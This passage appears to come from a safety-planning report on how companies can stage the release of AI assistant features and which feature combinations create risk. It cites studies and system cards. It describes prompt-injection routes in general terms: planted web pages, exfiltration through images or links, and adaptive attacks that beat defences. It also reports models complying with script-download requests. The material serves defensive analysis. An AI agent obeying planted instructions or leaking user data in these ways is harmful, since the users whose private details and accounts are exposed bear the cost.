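Most of the flags were false alarms. The program looked for telltale words, so it could flag a sentence such as "no API keys needed" as access to passwords. A person checked 200 flagged cases with the help of two AI models, and the results imply that about 18% of the program's flags were real risks, with a 95% confidence interval from 11% to 27%. By that estimate, at most about 14,000 pairs, or 7% of the total, are risky. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that one person did all the checking and could see the AI models' verdicts first, which may have influenced the judgments.

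Paper reviews can produce many false alarms. Reading files and sending data was by far the most common forbidden combination, appearing in 72% of flagged pairs, but the audit upheld only 2 of the 20 examples it checked. A reviewer who blocked every pair on such a list would mostly block harmless ones, and users would soon learn to ignore her.

Wang and colleagues next tested whether models would use the dangerous combinations. Under identical conditions, they directly asked different models to download and run a script. Claude Haiku 4.5 issued both commands in all nine trials, Opus 4.7 issued only the download command in eight and refused in one, and Sonnet 4.6 refused in all nine.

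They then kept the request the same and changed only the installed skills, using six models from other companies and three runs per model. This is the same-model comparison that a release planner needs, and its result was unexpected:

| Installed skills | Runs in which the model complied |
|---|---|
| None | 17 of 18 |
| One skill of the dangerous pair | 11 or 12 of 18 |
| Two unrelated skills | 12 of 18 |
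| The dangerous pair | 11 of 18 |

The dangerous pair did not make models more willing to comply than an unrelated pair did. With so few runs, the higher figure for no skills may be partly chance. The models also had no tools to carry out the request, so the experiment measured only whether they agreed to it.

This result seems to contradict SCR-Bench, where two skills were far worse than one. The experiments measured different things, though, and Xie and colleagues' own formula helps to reconcile them. They define the risk of a chain of skills as

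r = a × q

where a is the probability that the agent follows the chain and q is the probability that doing so ends in harm. Adding a skill can raise q from zero, because it makes the harmful action possible. Whether the agent goes down that path depends mostly on the model and the request. Wang and colleagues measured something close to a, for an explicit harmful request, and found that the skills did not raise it. In SCR-Bench, a run could count as a failure only if both a and q were above zero.

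A tester therefore has to keep two records, one of what the assistant can do and one of how readily it does those things. The first changes when the company adds a feature, and she can often establish it by inspecting the tools. The second can change with every new model, so she has to measure it again even if the features stay the same.

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Runaway Reaction*, report malicious behaviour from combinations of public skills that had each passed a security check.

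### Measuring prompt injection

Many of the dangerous pairs can fail through prompt injection, so testers would most like to know its success rate for each configuration. In Wang and colleagues' trials with short descriptions of paired abilities, models attempted the forbidden action in none of the 27 trials with planted instructions and in 17 of the 54 trials with direct or indirect requests from the user. In a separate check with instructions planted in files, the models did not attempt it in any of the 17 trials.

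These results are encouraging but weak. If planted instructions worked 10% of the time, there would still be about a 6% chance of seeing no successes in 27 trials. The models could run commands and read files but had no web browser, so the trials provide little evidence about an assistant that reads strangers' pages all day. Wang and colleagues also used a fixed set of instructions, whereas an attacker can keep trying. At a success rate of 1%, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

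An attack success rate can therefore be interpreted only alongside the configuration, the attacks, the number of attempts allowed and the safeguards in force. The simplest way to include a safeguard is to treat it as another column of the covering array. The tester runs the same attacks on memory and browsing with the confirmation step on and with it off. Suppose attacks succeed in 20% of runs without the confirmation step and in 2% with it. The company can report the 2%, but a reviewer also needs the 20%, because that is roughly the rate for a user who clicks "approve" without looking.

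Comparing rates over time requires the same care. If a company runs last year's attacks on this year's model and the success rate falls from 20% to 2%, the model may have become more resistant to attacks in general, or it may only have learned to recognise those attacks. Running both old and new attacks on both models would help show which explanation is right.

### Simulated settings and untested pairs

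Nearly all of these experiments took place in artificial environments. Xie and colleagues used mock environments in which the agent's actions had no real effects. This let them score every run exactly but left out the permission checks and other controls of a working product. Wang and colleagues switched off the permission prompts in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to give the model as much freedom as possible. They recorded the commands it issued, but not whether those commands succeeded. A real product might be safer than either experiment because of its controls, or less safe because its users have real bank accounts and face real attackers.

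Both teams also tested skills only up to pairs, so neither checked whether adding a third skill makes a safe pair dangerous. The covering array needs 6 configurations to cover every pair of features, but 10 to cover every triple. Neither team switched any of the five features on and off in a working assistant.

Of the ten pairs of features, only browsing with code execution has a close counterpart in the two teams' experiments, in the trials where models agreed or refused to download a script and run it. Browsing with computer use and computer use with code execution have only loose ones. The other seven pairs involve voice or long-term memory, which neither team tested. Xie and colleagues do cite earlier work in which poisoned memory steered an agent's later plans, so memory has had some study on its own. Neither team's results bear on whether a bystander's words could start an action in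 someone else's account through a voice feature.

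## Choosing a unit other than the named feature

In the tests of paired agent skills, the flow of information from one skill to the other mattered more than the skills' names. A company could therefore stage its release by how data moves through the assistant. It could also stage it by type of action, by application or by the measured ability of the whole system.

### Three properties of data flow

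The rule for leaks in the memory and browsing example had three inputs: private details, strangers' text and outgoing messages. Simon Willison's *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) warns against combining these three in one agent. Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", argues that an attacker who can get such an agent to read their text can make it collect private data and send it out.

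The number of tools doesn't matter, because a single tool can have all three properties. Willison describes a connector for GitHub, a site where programmers store code, that could read public reports that anyone can file, open private code and publish proposed changes. Companies usually fix such leaks by blocking the route through which data gets out, but they can't do that for a set of tools that a user has put together.

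Meta turned the idea into a rule for developers. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) defines three properties:

- **A:** the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state, for example by editing a record, or communicate externally.

Until someone finds a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these within a session. If a task needs all three, the agent must be supervised by a person or through another reliable check. Meta's example is an assistant that reads a user's email and sends replies. The developer can remove A by letting the assistant read only mail from trusted senders, remove B by running it in a test environment, or restrict C by having a person approve each draft.

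An agent can also change its pair of properties during a session. Meta describes one that first browses the web without access to private data, then loses the ability to communicate when it opens internal systems, and does not regain it.

In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) welcomed the rule because his trifecta covers only data theft, while "changing state" also covers an agent that deletes or alters something. He soon found that Meta's diagram wrongly labelled A with C as safe, because a stranger's web page can make an agent do damage even if the agent holds no private data. Meta then changed the label to "lower risk" and described the rule as a minimum.

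The other two pairs can also do harm. An agent with A and B can give its user a false answer that a stranger planted, and one with B and C can delete the wrong database by mistake. Meta lists both misinformation and agent mistakes among the problems the rule does not solve.

Property C is the hardest of the three to describe precisely. An agent can send data out by loading an image or by showing the user a link to click. Willison wrote in May 2026 about a Microsoft agent that could send email without approval only to its own user, but images in those emails could carry data to an outside server. Claude's chat product, which combined memories with a tool for opening web pages, had a similar gap. Anthropic had restricted the addresses the tool could open, but a researcher still extracted a user's name, home city and employer through links in a page that Claude had already fetched. Anthropic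 then stopped the tool from following such links, a change to one rule that determined whether the product had property C.

A company can withdraw a property separately from the named feature, at least in part. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached personal ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, limits outgoing requests that could carry sensitive data, but it doesn't stop planted instructions from reaching the model.

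Memory makes withdrawal harder because it outlasts a session, and Meta's rule applies to one session at a time. If an assistant has saved a false "fact" from a web page, a later session with access to the user's accounts but no browser seems to have only B and C, even though the page's text is still in memory. The company must either stop sessions that process untrustworthy input (A) from writing to memory or count memory itself as untrustworthy input.

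Evidence about data flow carries over unusually well to a new model. An upgrade can raise the failure rate, as it did in the paired-skills experiment. But if engineers have closed every outgoing connection, the new model can't leak data through them, however it responds to planted text. Adding the third property changes the risk of everything already running, so it fails the last test of a clean step, but the planner knows in advance which addition will have this effect.

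The rule might also become unnecessary. In August 2026, Anthropic published an evaluation it had commissioned, in which none of 720 planted-instruction attacks succeeded against three Claude models in its coding agent's automatic mode. The attacks came from only 72 scenarios, and even if they were independent, the true success rate could be as high as 0.4%. Willison wanted more independent confirmation. He had reason to be cautious, because a team of 14 researchers had earlier tested 12 published defences, most of which were originally reported to have near-zero attack success rates. According to Willison, attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

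### Types of action

A company could instead approve the actions the assistant may take with its features. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that approving a familiar service "is not the same as approving every action it exposes". Searching support tickets, changing them, sending messages outside the company and administering the service carry different risks. A planner could sort actions into read-only actions, reversible changes and irreversible changes, then decide which need a person's confirmation.

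OpenAI also offers a way to measure a step of this kind, the "maximum completed effect", which is the most consequential result an agent can produce before someone else must make another decision. If an agent drafts emails and a person sends them, the email tool's maximum completed effect is a bad draft. If the agent read sensitive records earlier, those may still leak by another path, even though a person must confirm the email.

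Published scales of autonomy use similar distinctions. The oldest known one in this line is a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote control of undersea equipment, according to *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026). Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, describe a five-level scale from the oil company ExxonMobil:

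- **A1:** a person calls the agent for one small task at a time.
- **A2:** the agent recommends, and people carry out every action.
- **A3:** the agent acts under supervision. Each action needs approval, must be reversible or must come with some way to limit the damage.
- **A4:** people set the goal and the limits, but do not approve individual actions, some of which may be irreversible.
- **A5:** the agent runs an operation within a policy that people wrote beforehand.

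Zheng and colleagues assess the agent's capability separately. One of their agents finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. Each of its component agents ranked third out of five for capability, but together they ranked fourth, so the reviewers used the rank of the whole system. The reviewers then allowed it to operate only at autonomy level A3. Zheng and colleagues write that the company could move it down to A2 and back up without assessing its capability again. An autonomy level is therefore easy to withdraw and restore, provided the agent itself stays the same.

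*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) shows why feature names can't replace such a scale. In its example, a user asks an agent that can browse the web, run code and control a computer to explain the economic impact of generative AI. The tools and the request stay the same, and only the user's role changes, from operator to collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. At the lowest level, the agent suggests searches while the user does the research. At the highest, the agent writes the whole report and the user can only watch or shut it down.

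A reviewer needs to name the scale as well as the level. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares several scales. In one of them the AI is the consultant at level 2, while in Feng and colleagues' scale the user is the consultant at level 3.

It can also be hard to tell whether an action is reversible. Zheng and colleagues reasonably count a change to source code as reversible and a command to a chemical plant as irreversible. But they also describe the repairs to the drilling data as reversible, while warning that an uncontrolled repair can corrupt other data that depend on it. Someone can undo the repair, but perhaps not the decisions people made using the corrupted data. Zheng and colleagues describe two of their own company's systems and give no before-and-after error figures, so their framework has little evidence behind it yet.

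Confirmation is an even less certain boundary. Willison reports a study that Anthropic published when it made automatic approval the default in most plans for its coding agent. In each of 1,053 paid testers' sessions, Anthropic replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while the automatic check would have blocked 89%. Anthropic had an interest in the comparison, but the testers' low refusal rate is worrying on its own. A release step that allows "irreversible actions with confirmation" may in practice be nearly the same as one that allows them without confirmation.

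### Application domain

A company that took the intended use as its unit, as Khlaaf proposes, would assess the same assistant separately for hospitals and for banks, because a risk that appears in both may have different sources and consequences in each.

Of the alternatives, the customer's industry comes closest to a road condition. A company can stop serving hospitals and keep serving banks. Adding hospitals need not affect the banks, as long as the two don't share data and the company doesn't change their common model to suit one of them. Some evidence carries over from one industry to another, such as tests of whether the assistant quotes a document correctly, but its record with loan applications is little help in predicting how well it will handle drug doses.

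The unit works less well in a consumer product. Someone who uses ChatGPT for cooking can ask about a drug dose in the next message, and software would have to recognise the change of subject from the text alone. With memory on, details from the medical question could also influence a later conversation about insurance, so two applications that the company had approved separately would interact.

### Measured ability

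AI developers also set thresholds for dangerous abilities, such as carrying out cyberattacks or helping to make biological weapons. The thresholds apply to what the whole system can do, whichever features are on. When tests show that a system has reached one, the developer must add safeguards or restrict access, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra's cyber functions.

Testing the whole system can catch interactions that separate feature reviews miss. Suppose a company decides to act if its assistant can break into a test network in 20% of attempts. In this invented example, the assistant succeeds in 2% of attempts without extra features, 3% with browsing, 9% with code execution and 30% with both. Each feature passes its own review, but the two together exceed the threshold. Tests of the whole system would catch the problem even if nobody had thought of that pair, as long as someone ran them with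 both features on.

A threshold is hard to use as a release step, however. A company can set a precise score, but a model's result depends on the tools and attempts that testers allow, so a low score may only mean that they didn't try hard enough. The company also can't switch off an ability the way it can switch off browsing. If it removes code execution, the model can still write a harmful program for a user to run. And once the system gets a new tool, an earlier result is no longer a safe upper limit on what it can do.

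Feng and colleagues criticize thresholds that depend on whether an agent can finish a task entirely by itself. They cite Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which uses tasks such as automated AI research. Suppose one agent can earn money without help and another needs a user to click "approve" once. The first crosses the threshold and the second doesn't, although their risks are similar. Feng and colleagues would instead measure how much help an agent needs. Testers would first let it work alone, then add approvals, then advice, and so on until it succeeds. This could take five rounds, but it would show how close the second agent is to the threshold.

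A company can use a threshold to decide when to stop or add protection, but not which ability to release next. The organisation that deploys the assistant mostly controls the application domain. The remaining practical ways for a developer to plan a general release are by feature name, data flow or type of action.

### One release planned in three ways

If a company starts with a plain chatbot assistant and releases all five features by name, in the same order as before, the plan looks like this.

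| Release | Combination that first appears | What to test again | Evidence that carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Voice | Speech with the plain chatbot | Answers and refusals when the request is spoken | Most of the chatbot's text record, but nothing about bystanders |
| 2. Memory | Voice and memory, which can store a bystander's words | Voice with memory on | Voice results for users who leave memory off |
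| 3. Browsing | Memory and browsing, which together have A, B and C | Memory and voice, with planted web pages | The accuracy of memory, but nothing about planted instructions |
| 4. Computer use | Browsing and computer use, which let a web page steer the user's accounts | All three earlier features | How often the model obeyed the same planted instructions in release 3 |
| 5. Code execution | Computer use and code execution, which can upload a file the assistant wrote | All four earlier features | Tests of the sandbox, if its network stays closed |

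The most dangerous combination appears in the third release, when the company adds what looks like a modest ability to read web pages.

To plan by data flow, the company first has to work out which properties each feature has. Memory has B. Browsing has A, and also C if the assistant can request any address. Computer use has A and C, plus B once the user logs in to an account. Code execution has C if its sandbox has a network connection. Voice has A if the microphone picks up other people.

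| Stage | Combination that first appears | What to test again | Evidence that carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. B: memory, and code execution on the user's own files without a network | Stored details with programs that can search them | The chatbot with memory on | The chatbot's record with memory off |
| 2. A and B: voice, and browsing at approved addresses | Private details with strangers' text | Memory, for false facts from web pages or bystanders | The check that nothing leaves the sandbox |
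| 3. A and C: open browsing, and computer use in an empty browser with memory off | Strangers' text with outside actions | Whether private details can reach these sessions | How often the model obeyed the same planted instructions in stage 2 |
| 4. B and C: computer use in the user's accounts, on trusted content only | Private details with outside actions | The content filter, and whether memory still holds strangers' text | Accuracy of clicking and typing in stage 3 |
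| 5. A, B and C with approval: computer use in the user's email | All three properties | Planted instructions with approval on and off | Accuracy from stages 3 and 4 |

This plan delays the full combination until the last stage, but it splits browsing into two parts and computer use into three. Users may struggle to understand why the assistant can read their calendar in one session and search the web in another, but not do both in the same session. The best evidence from the earlier stages was proof that one of the properties was missing, and that evidence no longer applies at Stage 5.

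A plan by type of action gives users all five features at once, in a limited form.

| Step | Combination that first appears | What to test again | Evidence that carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read and suggest, without changing or sending anything | Private details with strangers' text | All ten pairs of features, in read-only form | The chatbot's record |
| 2. Reversible changes with confirmation, such as a calendar entry | A stranger's page with a change to the user's records | Undo, and whether the confirmation shows the real effect | Suggestions from step 1, compared with what users then did |
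| 3. Reversible changes without confirmation | Several changes in a row that nobody has checked | Undo for the whole series | The share of changes that users refused in step 2 |
| 4. Irreversible actions with confirmation, such as an email or a payment | Strangers' text, private details and outgoing messages | Planted instructions with confirmation on and off | Accuracy in choosing changes, but not the undo tests |
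| 5. Irreversible actions without confirmation, below a spending limit | A stranger's page with a payment that nobody sees first | The limit, including many small payments | The share of actions that users refused in step 4 |

If the assistant writes the address of a page it requests, the company has to count the request as sending. If the company counts every request as reading, it releases the full combination of A, B and C to every user in step 1. OpenAI makes a related point that reading sensitive data may change nothing in a system, but disclosing that data is not always reversible.

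ExxonMobil's scale is too coarse for this plan because its A3 would cover steps 2, 3 and 4. It would not distinguish undoing a calendar entry from approving a payment.

The plan by type of action doesn't reduce the initial testing, since all 32 configurations are available from the first day. It provides better evidence because the assistant attempts the same tasks at every step while the amount of human checking changes. Waymo does something similar when it drives a new area with a trained operator and later removes the operator. The refusal rates are useful only if users read what they approve, so the company should occasionally insert a harmless but obviously wrong request and count how many people refuse it.

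A developer should probably order its releases by type of action and check the three data-flow properties at each step. The ordering controls how bad a failure can be, and the check catches the combination that the ordering can easily misclassify.

### Keeping the name

Even so, a company has good reasons to keep feature names. Users can understand a switch labelled "memory" and turn it off, but they can't easily tell whether a session has properties B and C. Named features also make it easier for regulators to check compliance. After California ordered Waymo off the freeways, anyone who saw a driverless Waymo on one would have known that the company had broken the order. An order to turn off browsing would be nearly as easy to check, but checking an order about data flow would require inspecting the software.

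Records are also organized by feature name. OpenAI advises companies to keep an inventory of approved capabilities, in which each has an owner, an expected effect, a list of permitted deployments and an emergency way to disable it. After an incident, an investigator can look up a feature in old release notes and find out who had it and when. There are no comparable public records for "sessions with A and C".

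A feature can change while its name stays the same. OpenAI gives the example of a connector that can only read until an update also lets it write. It recommends keeping the new action off until the owner has reviewed it, and showing reviewers the proposed effect and its destination along with the name of the service. A company could apply this in its release record by listing each feature's data-flow properties and permitted actions, and treating any change to them as a new step.

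The unit should also include the version. The 2025 upgrade to ChatGPT's memory gave the assistant far more private information to use, but it would have changed neither of the other two entries.

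## The order in which AI features were released, and the combinations held back

OpenAI released browsing and code execution first, then voice, memory and computer use, over 22 months from March 2023. Memory and browsing together could leak private details. ChatGPT first had both when memory was added, whereas the plan by feature name in the previous section added browsing after memory.

This history comes from launch posts and system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with a model or product. Companies don't publish every test, so they may have run some that don't appear in these documents.

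### Five features, released one at a time

The entries for browsing and code execution come from OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), those for voice from OpenAI's *ChatGPT can now see, hear, and speak* (2023), and those for memory from OpenAI's February 2024 announcement. OpenAI released computer use in a separate product, Operator, with its *Operator System Card* (2025).

| Feature | Released | New risks named | Main restriction | Published assessment |
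|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browsing | 23 March 2023 | Prompt injection, spam, misuse of data sent to a plugin | Could fetch pages but not submit forms | On its own |
| Code execution | 23 March 2023 | Programs with unintended effects outside the chat | Sandbox without internet access | On its own |
| Voice | 25 September 2023 | Impersonation and fraud | Voice chat only | On its own |
| Memory | 13 February 2024 | Privacy and bias | No unprompted storing of sensitive details, such as health | On its own |
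| Computer use | 23 January 2025 | Harmful tasks, costly mistakes, prompt injection | Confirmations, refusals, supervision on sensitive sites | New ability tested, other ratings carried over from GPT-4o |

OpenAI announced browsing and code execution on the same day but kept them separate. It expected the limit on the browser to reduce some risks without eliminating them, and it accepted that a sandbox without internet access would be less useful. If a stranger's web page led ChatGPT to write a harmful program, the program could not send data out, though the browser still could through its page requests.

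The same announcement included a plugin that searched a person's or company's files, notes and emails. OpenAI judged that it had no external effects and that its main risk was privacy. That is true of the plugin on its own, just as memory on its own can't leak anything in Spera's model. But users could switch on several plugins for one conversation, and OpenAI's testers had found that plugins without safeguards could send fraudulent emails. OpenAI didn't discuss the effects of combining file search with such a plugin.

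The model behind ChatGPT's voice could imitate a person from a few seconds of recorded speech. OpenAI therefore released it only for conversation, with five voices made with professional actors. Voice cloning was easy to withhold because ordinary conversation doesn't need it. A second system turned the user's speech into text, so the chatbot received the kind of input it already handled. OpenAI didn't discuss other people talking near the microphone.

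The restrictions on memory also concerned privacy. Each GPT, a custom version of ChatGPT that a user builds for one purpose, was to have its own memory, so a book recommender would not have access to what the user had told ChatGPT elsewhere. This keeps details from spreading between applications, but it doesn't stop them from leaking through a web request. OpenAI's announcement, which came eleven months after its first browsing tool, mentioned neither browsing nor prompt injection. It was a product post and not a safety report, so it is weak evidence of what OpenAI tested. Still, an outsider looking for a review of memory combined with browsing would have found only a discussion of privacy.

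OpenAI published a much fuller assessment for Operator. It ran the agent without safeguards on 100 typical tasks and found 13 errors, five of them hard to undo or possibly severe. In one of those five, Operator set a medication reminder for the wrong date. According to OpenAI, asking the user to confirm important actions cut this risk by about 90%.

OpenAI also graded Operator on four severe risks under its Preparedness Framework, which it uses to decide what abilities need extra protection. It reused GPT-4o's grades for persuasion and cybersecurity and retested only weapons and autonomy, the risks it thought visual browsing could plausibly affect. This is a reasonable way to review an added feature if the reviewer correctly judges which risks the feature can change.

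Operator's low risk grades also depended on its clumsiness in using a computer. In one biology test, it reached the right page for a virus's genetic sequence in all ten attempts but never copied the first 60 letters correctly. It created a Bitcoin wallet in 10% of attempts, compared with 86% for GPT-4o. OpenAI traced the failures largely to Operator's having to read values off the screen and edit code with a cursor. A later release that let the agent save text to a file or run commands directly could remove that obstacle.

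### Browsing with code, and computer use without it

OpenAI's deep research, an agent that searches the web for many minutes to write a report, combined browsing with code execution and the user's own files in February 2025. The *Deep Research System Card* (2025) describes an attack that closely matches the leak rule. A user pastes code containing a secret key, and the agent reads a malicious page that gets it to request a web address containing the key. OpenAI blocked the last step by not letting the agent write its own addresses, and it kept the Python sandbox offline.

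The published test covers less than that. OpenAI named two harms from prompt injection, wrong answers and stolen data, but all five types of attack in its table tried to change the answer, for example by making the agent write "hacked" or advertise a website. For stolen data, OpenAI relied on the blocked route, so it had no success rate to measure. The card covers privacy and code execution under separate headings and gives a safeguard for each.

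By April 2025, ChatGPT's main models combined more features than deep research had. OpenAI's (2025) system card for o3 and o4-mini lists browsing, Python, file search and memory among the models' tools. Six days earlier, OpenAI had extended memory to all of a user's past conversations. Ordinary chat therefore already combined memory and browsing when OpenAI decided, three months later, to keep memory out of its new agent.

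In May 2025 OpenAI replaced the GPT-4o model in Operator with one based on o3, a much stronger programmer, but did not give the new version its own coding environment or terminal, the text window in which programmers type commands. In an addendum on the change, OpenAI (2025) gives the lack of these tools as one reason for keeping the risk rating below "High". The other reasons were that the model had little extra training and did worse than o3 on biology tests.

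An agent without its own coding environment can still run code if it has a browser, because it can use an environment that someone else hosts. OpenAI tested whether the first version of Operator could predict a protein's structure by following a notebook on a website that runs code, and it succeeded in two of ten attempts. Withholding a feature therefore restricts an agent less if another feature gives it access to a substitute.

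### ChatGPT agent

On 17 July 2025, OpenAI combined these lines of work in ChatGPT agent. It had Operator's visual browser, a faster text browser, deep research's ability to combine sources, a terminal, and connectors that let it read information from apps such as Gmail. *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) describes how these tools shared one virtual computer, so the agent could download a file, change it with a command in the terminal and view the result in the browser. OpenAI warned that the overall risk was higher than before.

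OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) confirms that the company treated the launch as "High" in biology and chemistry, the level for a model that could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this, and called the rating precautionary. It reasoned that recent models had been close to the threshold, and that several increases in capability that each look minor "considered in isolation" can together take a model across it. A company that compared each release only with the previous one could miss this.

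Modest outside evidence suggested that the combination mattered. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found the agent roughly equal to o3 on tasks that gained little from gathering several sources, and better on tasks that gained more. On ten very hard questions that depended on searching the literature, the agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. SecureBio's virologists also found that they could combine background, experimental design and protocols in a single request. However, ten questions is a very small sample, and the agent's behaviour apparently changed during testing, when it began to answer after about 15 seconds instead of working through a long series of steps.

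The cybersecurity rating is harder to interpret. OpenAI rated the agent below "High" because it performed about as well as o3, but OpenAI focused on tests with browsing turned off, since a model with a browser might look up the solutions to public challenges. This made the comparison between models fairer, but it left out one of the features that the launch combined, and the agent that customers received could always browse.

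OpenAI restricted particular combinations of features. The terminal could send only requests that download images or certain datasets, such as official government ones. The agent had to ask before making a purchase or sending an email, and on sensitive sites it paused if the user stopped watching. OpenAI also turned memory off to prevent planted instructions from extracting what ChatGPT remembered. It said it might revisit the limits on the terminal and memory.

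Memory stayed available in ordinary chat, so OpenAI had postponed a combination of features without postponing either one. Waymo later did something similar when it excluded only the fast roads at risk of flooding. OpenAI's decision is good evidence that a company can stage the release of combinations of AI features.

It's less clear how much the restriction protected users. The agent could still read a user's email through a connector, so it could see private details, read strangers' text and take actions. Users could also switch to agent mode in the middle of any conversation, and ChatGPT's earlier replies might already have contained something from memory. OpenAI tested whether planted instructions could extract data from the conversation, or make the agent fetch data and then leak it. In the second test the model resisted 67% of attacks, compared with 75% for the o3 version of Operator,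 although these figures don't include the effect of monitors and confirmations. OpenAI's published prompt injection results cover the two browsers but give no separate figure for the terminal.

OpenAI may since have turned memory on in agent mode. *ChatGPT Agent*, an entry in the AI Agent Index, a public catalogue of agents, describes the product as able to use chat history and stored memories. The entry lists GPT-5.1 among the available models, so it is later than the launch, but it may describe ChatGPT as a whole rather than agent mode. If OpenAI did turn memory on, the change completed the combination of features it had avoided in July 2025, and needed a more thorough review than a change to one setting would suggest.

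### Anthropic's case for releasing computer use early

Anthropic released computer use in a public beta for developers in October 2024, three months before OpenAI. The company assigns each model an AI Safety Level, and higher levels require stronger safeguards. The model at the time, an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, needed only Level 2. Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* argues that it was probably better to introduce the feature then than to add it for the first time to a model with much more serious risks.

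The model was also not very good at computer use. It scored 14.9% on OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer tasks, which was about twice the next-best system's score but far below the 70–75% typical of people. Anthropic saw computer use mainly as a way for a model to apply skills it already had, and so worried more about present harms such as prompt injection than about catastrophic ones.

Anthropic left much of the separation from other features to its customers. According to the passage that Willison (2024) quotes, it recommended a dedicated virtual machine, limited access to sensitive data, internet access only to the sites a task required, and a person to check sensitive actions. These measures would remove private details or ways to send data out from many sessions, but a developer could ignore them. OpenAI built comparable limits into Operator, which it sold to consumers.

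In August 2025 Anthropic moved the feature into the user's own browser with a pilot of Claude for Chrome. The risk changed because a browser is often logged in to the user's accounts, and because web pages can hide instructions in places only an agent would read, such as an invisible form field or the title of a tab. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* describes permissions for individual sites, confirmations for risky actions, and a block on financial services, adult content and pirated material.

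Anthropic ran its published attack tests in autonomous mode, in which the user opts out of most confirmations. The results are more useful because they don't depend on an attentive user. The new safeguards roughly halved the attacks' success rate, to 11.2%. That was lower than the rate for the older computer use feature, but Anthropic still considered it too high for a wider release. Anthropic said it was running the pilot partly because internal tests can't reproduce everything people do in a browser.

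Anthropic later lifted the block on financial sites. In safety guidance that refers to Claude Opus 4.8, it says that Claude asks for permission before opening such a site, while adult and pirated sites remain blocked. By then Anthropic reported that fewer than 0.08% of attacks succeeded in its internal tests of known attacks. Website categories are much like road conditions here, because the company can name one, exclude it and later restore it while the rest of the browser keeps working. The comparison is imperfect, since Anthropic acknowledges that it has probably not identified every site in the blocked categories.

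### Lockdown Mode, risk labels and Astra's cyber functions

OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode for organisations in February 2026. According to its *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), the mode limits or turns off live web access, images in responses, deep research, agent mode, network access in Canvas (ChatGPT's editing workspace), live connectors and file downloads. Browsing still works, but only on copies of pages that OpenAI has already stored, so no live request leaves its network.

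The list covers the ways data can get out, and it doesn't include memory. OpenAI had made the opposite choice with ChatGPT agent, removing one source of private details but leaving the agent able to act on websites. Lockdown Mode separates private details from outgoing requests more thoroughly, because one rule about those requests covers many features, whereas private details can come from memory, a connector or the conversation itself. It also takes more away from users, who lose agent mode entirely.

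An organisation's administrator can make exceptions by choosing which apps remain available in Lockdown Mode and which actions each app may take. A planner can therefore stage a release by type of action, but each exception that lets the assistant send something may reopen a route that the mode was meant to close.

The "Elevated Risk" labels instead keep the feature available and warn the user. OpenAI uses them in ChatGPT, its Atlas browser and its coding agent Codex. One appears beside the setting that gives Codex network access, where a developer can list the sites Codex may access and the kinds of request it may make. OpenAI plans to remove a label once safeguards have reduced the risk enough for general use.

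Network access for code has changed in steps. In 2023, ChatGPT's programs had none. In 2025, the agent's terminal could download a few kinds of data, and by 2026 a developer could set the limits in Codex. These steps are nearly as easy to describe as speed limits. But the label covers only one feature, and a developer whose project contains passwords sees the same warning as one whose project is empty.

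On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity and that only a small group of testers would get its full cyber functions, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Under the thresholds OpenAI published alongside deep research, a model at that level could find and exploit unknown security flaws entirely by itself.

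A program's owner and an attacker can both ask for flaws in it, using the same code execution feature. The boundary therefore depends on how well OpenAI's safeguards detect dangerous requests. Fourteen months earlier, OpenAI had rated an agent with a browser and a terminal below "High" in cybersecurity. The largest change since then was in the model, so a planner who reviewed only new tools would have missed it.

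### Which launch carries the risk

A risky set of features comes into existence when the last of its members arrives. If M is the set and t(f) the release date of feature f, then

t(M) = the latest t(f) among the features in M

Launching the feature that completes a combination carries the risk of the whole combination, however modest the feature looks. Memory is the clearest example, since OpenAI presented it as a convenience that raised privacy questions.

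The order of release determines when these reviews happen. Suppose a company considers five pairs risky: memory with browsing, memory with computer use, browsing with computer use, browsing with code execution, and computer use with code execution. The table shows how many of these pairs each launch completes under three release orders.

| Order of release | Risky pairs completed at each launch |
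|---|---|
| Browsing, code execution, voice, memory, computer use (OpenAI's order) | 0, 1, 0, 1, 3 |
| Voice, memory, browsing, computer use, code execution (the earlier plan) | 0, 0, 1, 2, 2 |
| Computer use, browsing, code execution, voice, memory | 0, 1, 2, 0, 2 |

The total is five in every row because each pair is completed exactly once. Changing the order can't remove a risky combination, but it can spread out the work or put the hardest review after the company has learned from easier ones. In OpenAI's order, computer use completes three pairs at once. Releasing computer use first makes its launch look easy, but it leaves two pairs to review when memory is added at the end, and by then the company may regard memory as a routine addition.

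Counting pairs of features treats all pairs as equally serious, though some are worse than others. It also assumes that a feature is harmless on its own, but computer use in a user's email account can do harm without any other feature. Computer use therefore needs a full review wherever it falls in the release order, unless the company starts with a narrower version, such as one that works in an empty browser.

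The model should also count as part of each combination. Anthropic's case for releasing computer use early is convincing for a weak model, because its mistakes do less harm and the company has time to learn about attacks. But the tests of paired skills showed that those lessons may not carry over to a new model. A company that releases computer use early therefore commits to reviewing every combination at each major upgrade. Anthropic expected that computer use might make the risks of later models worse.

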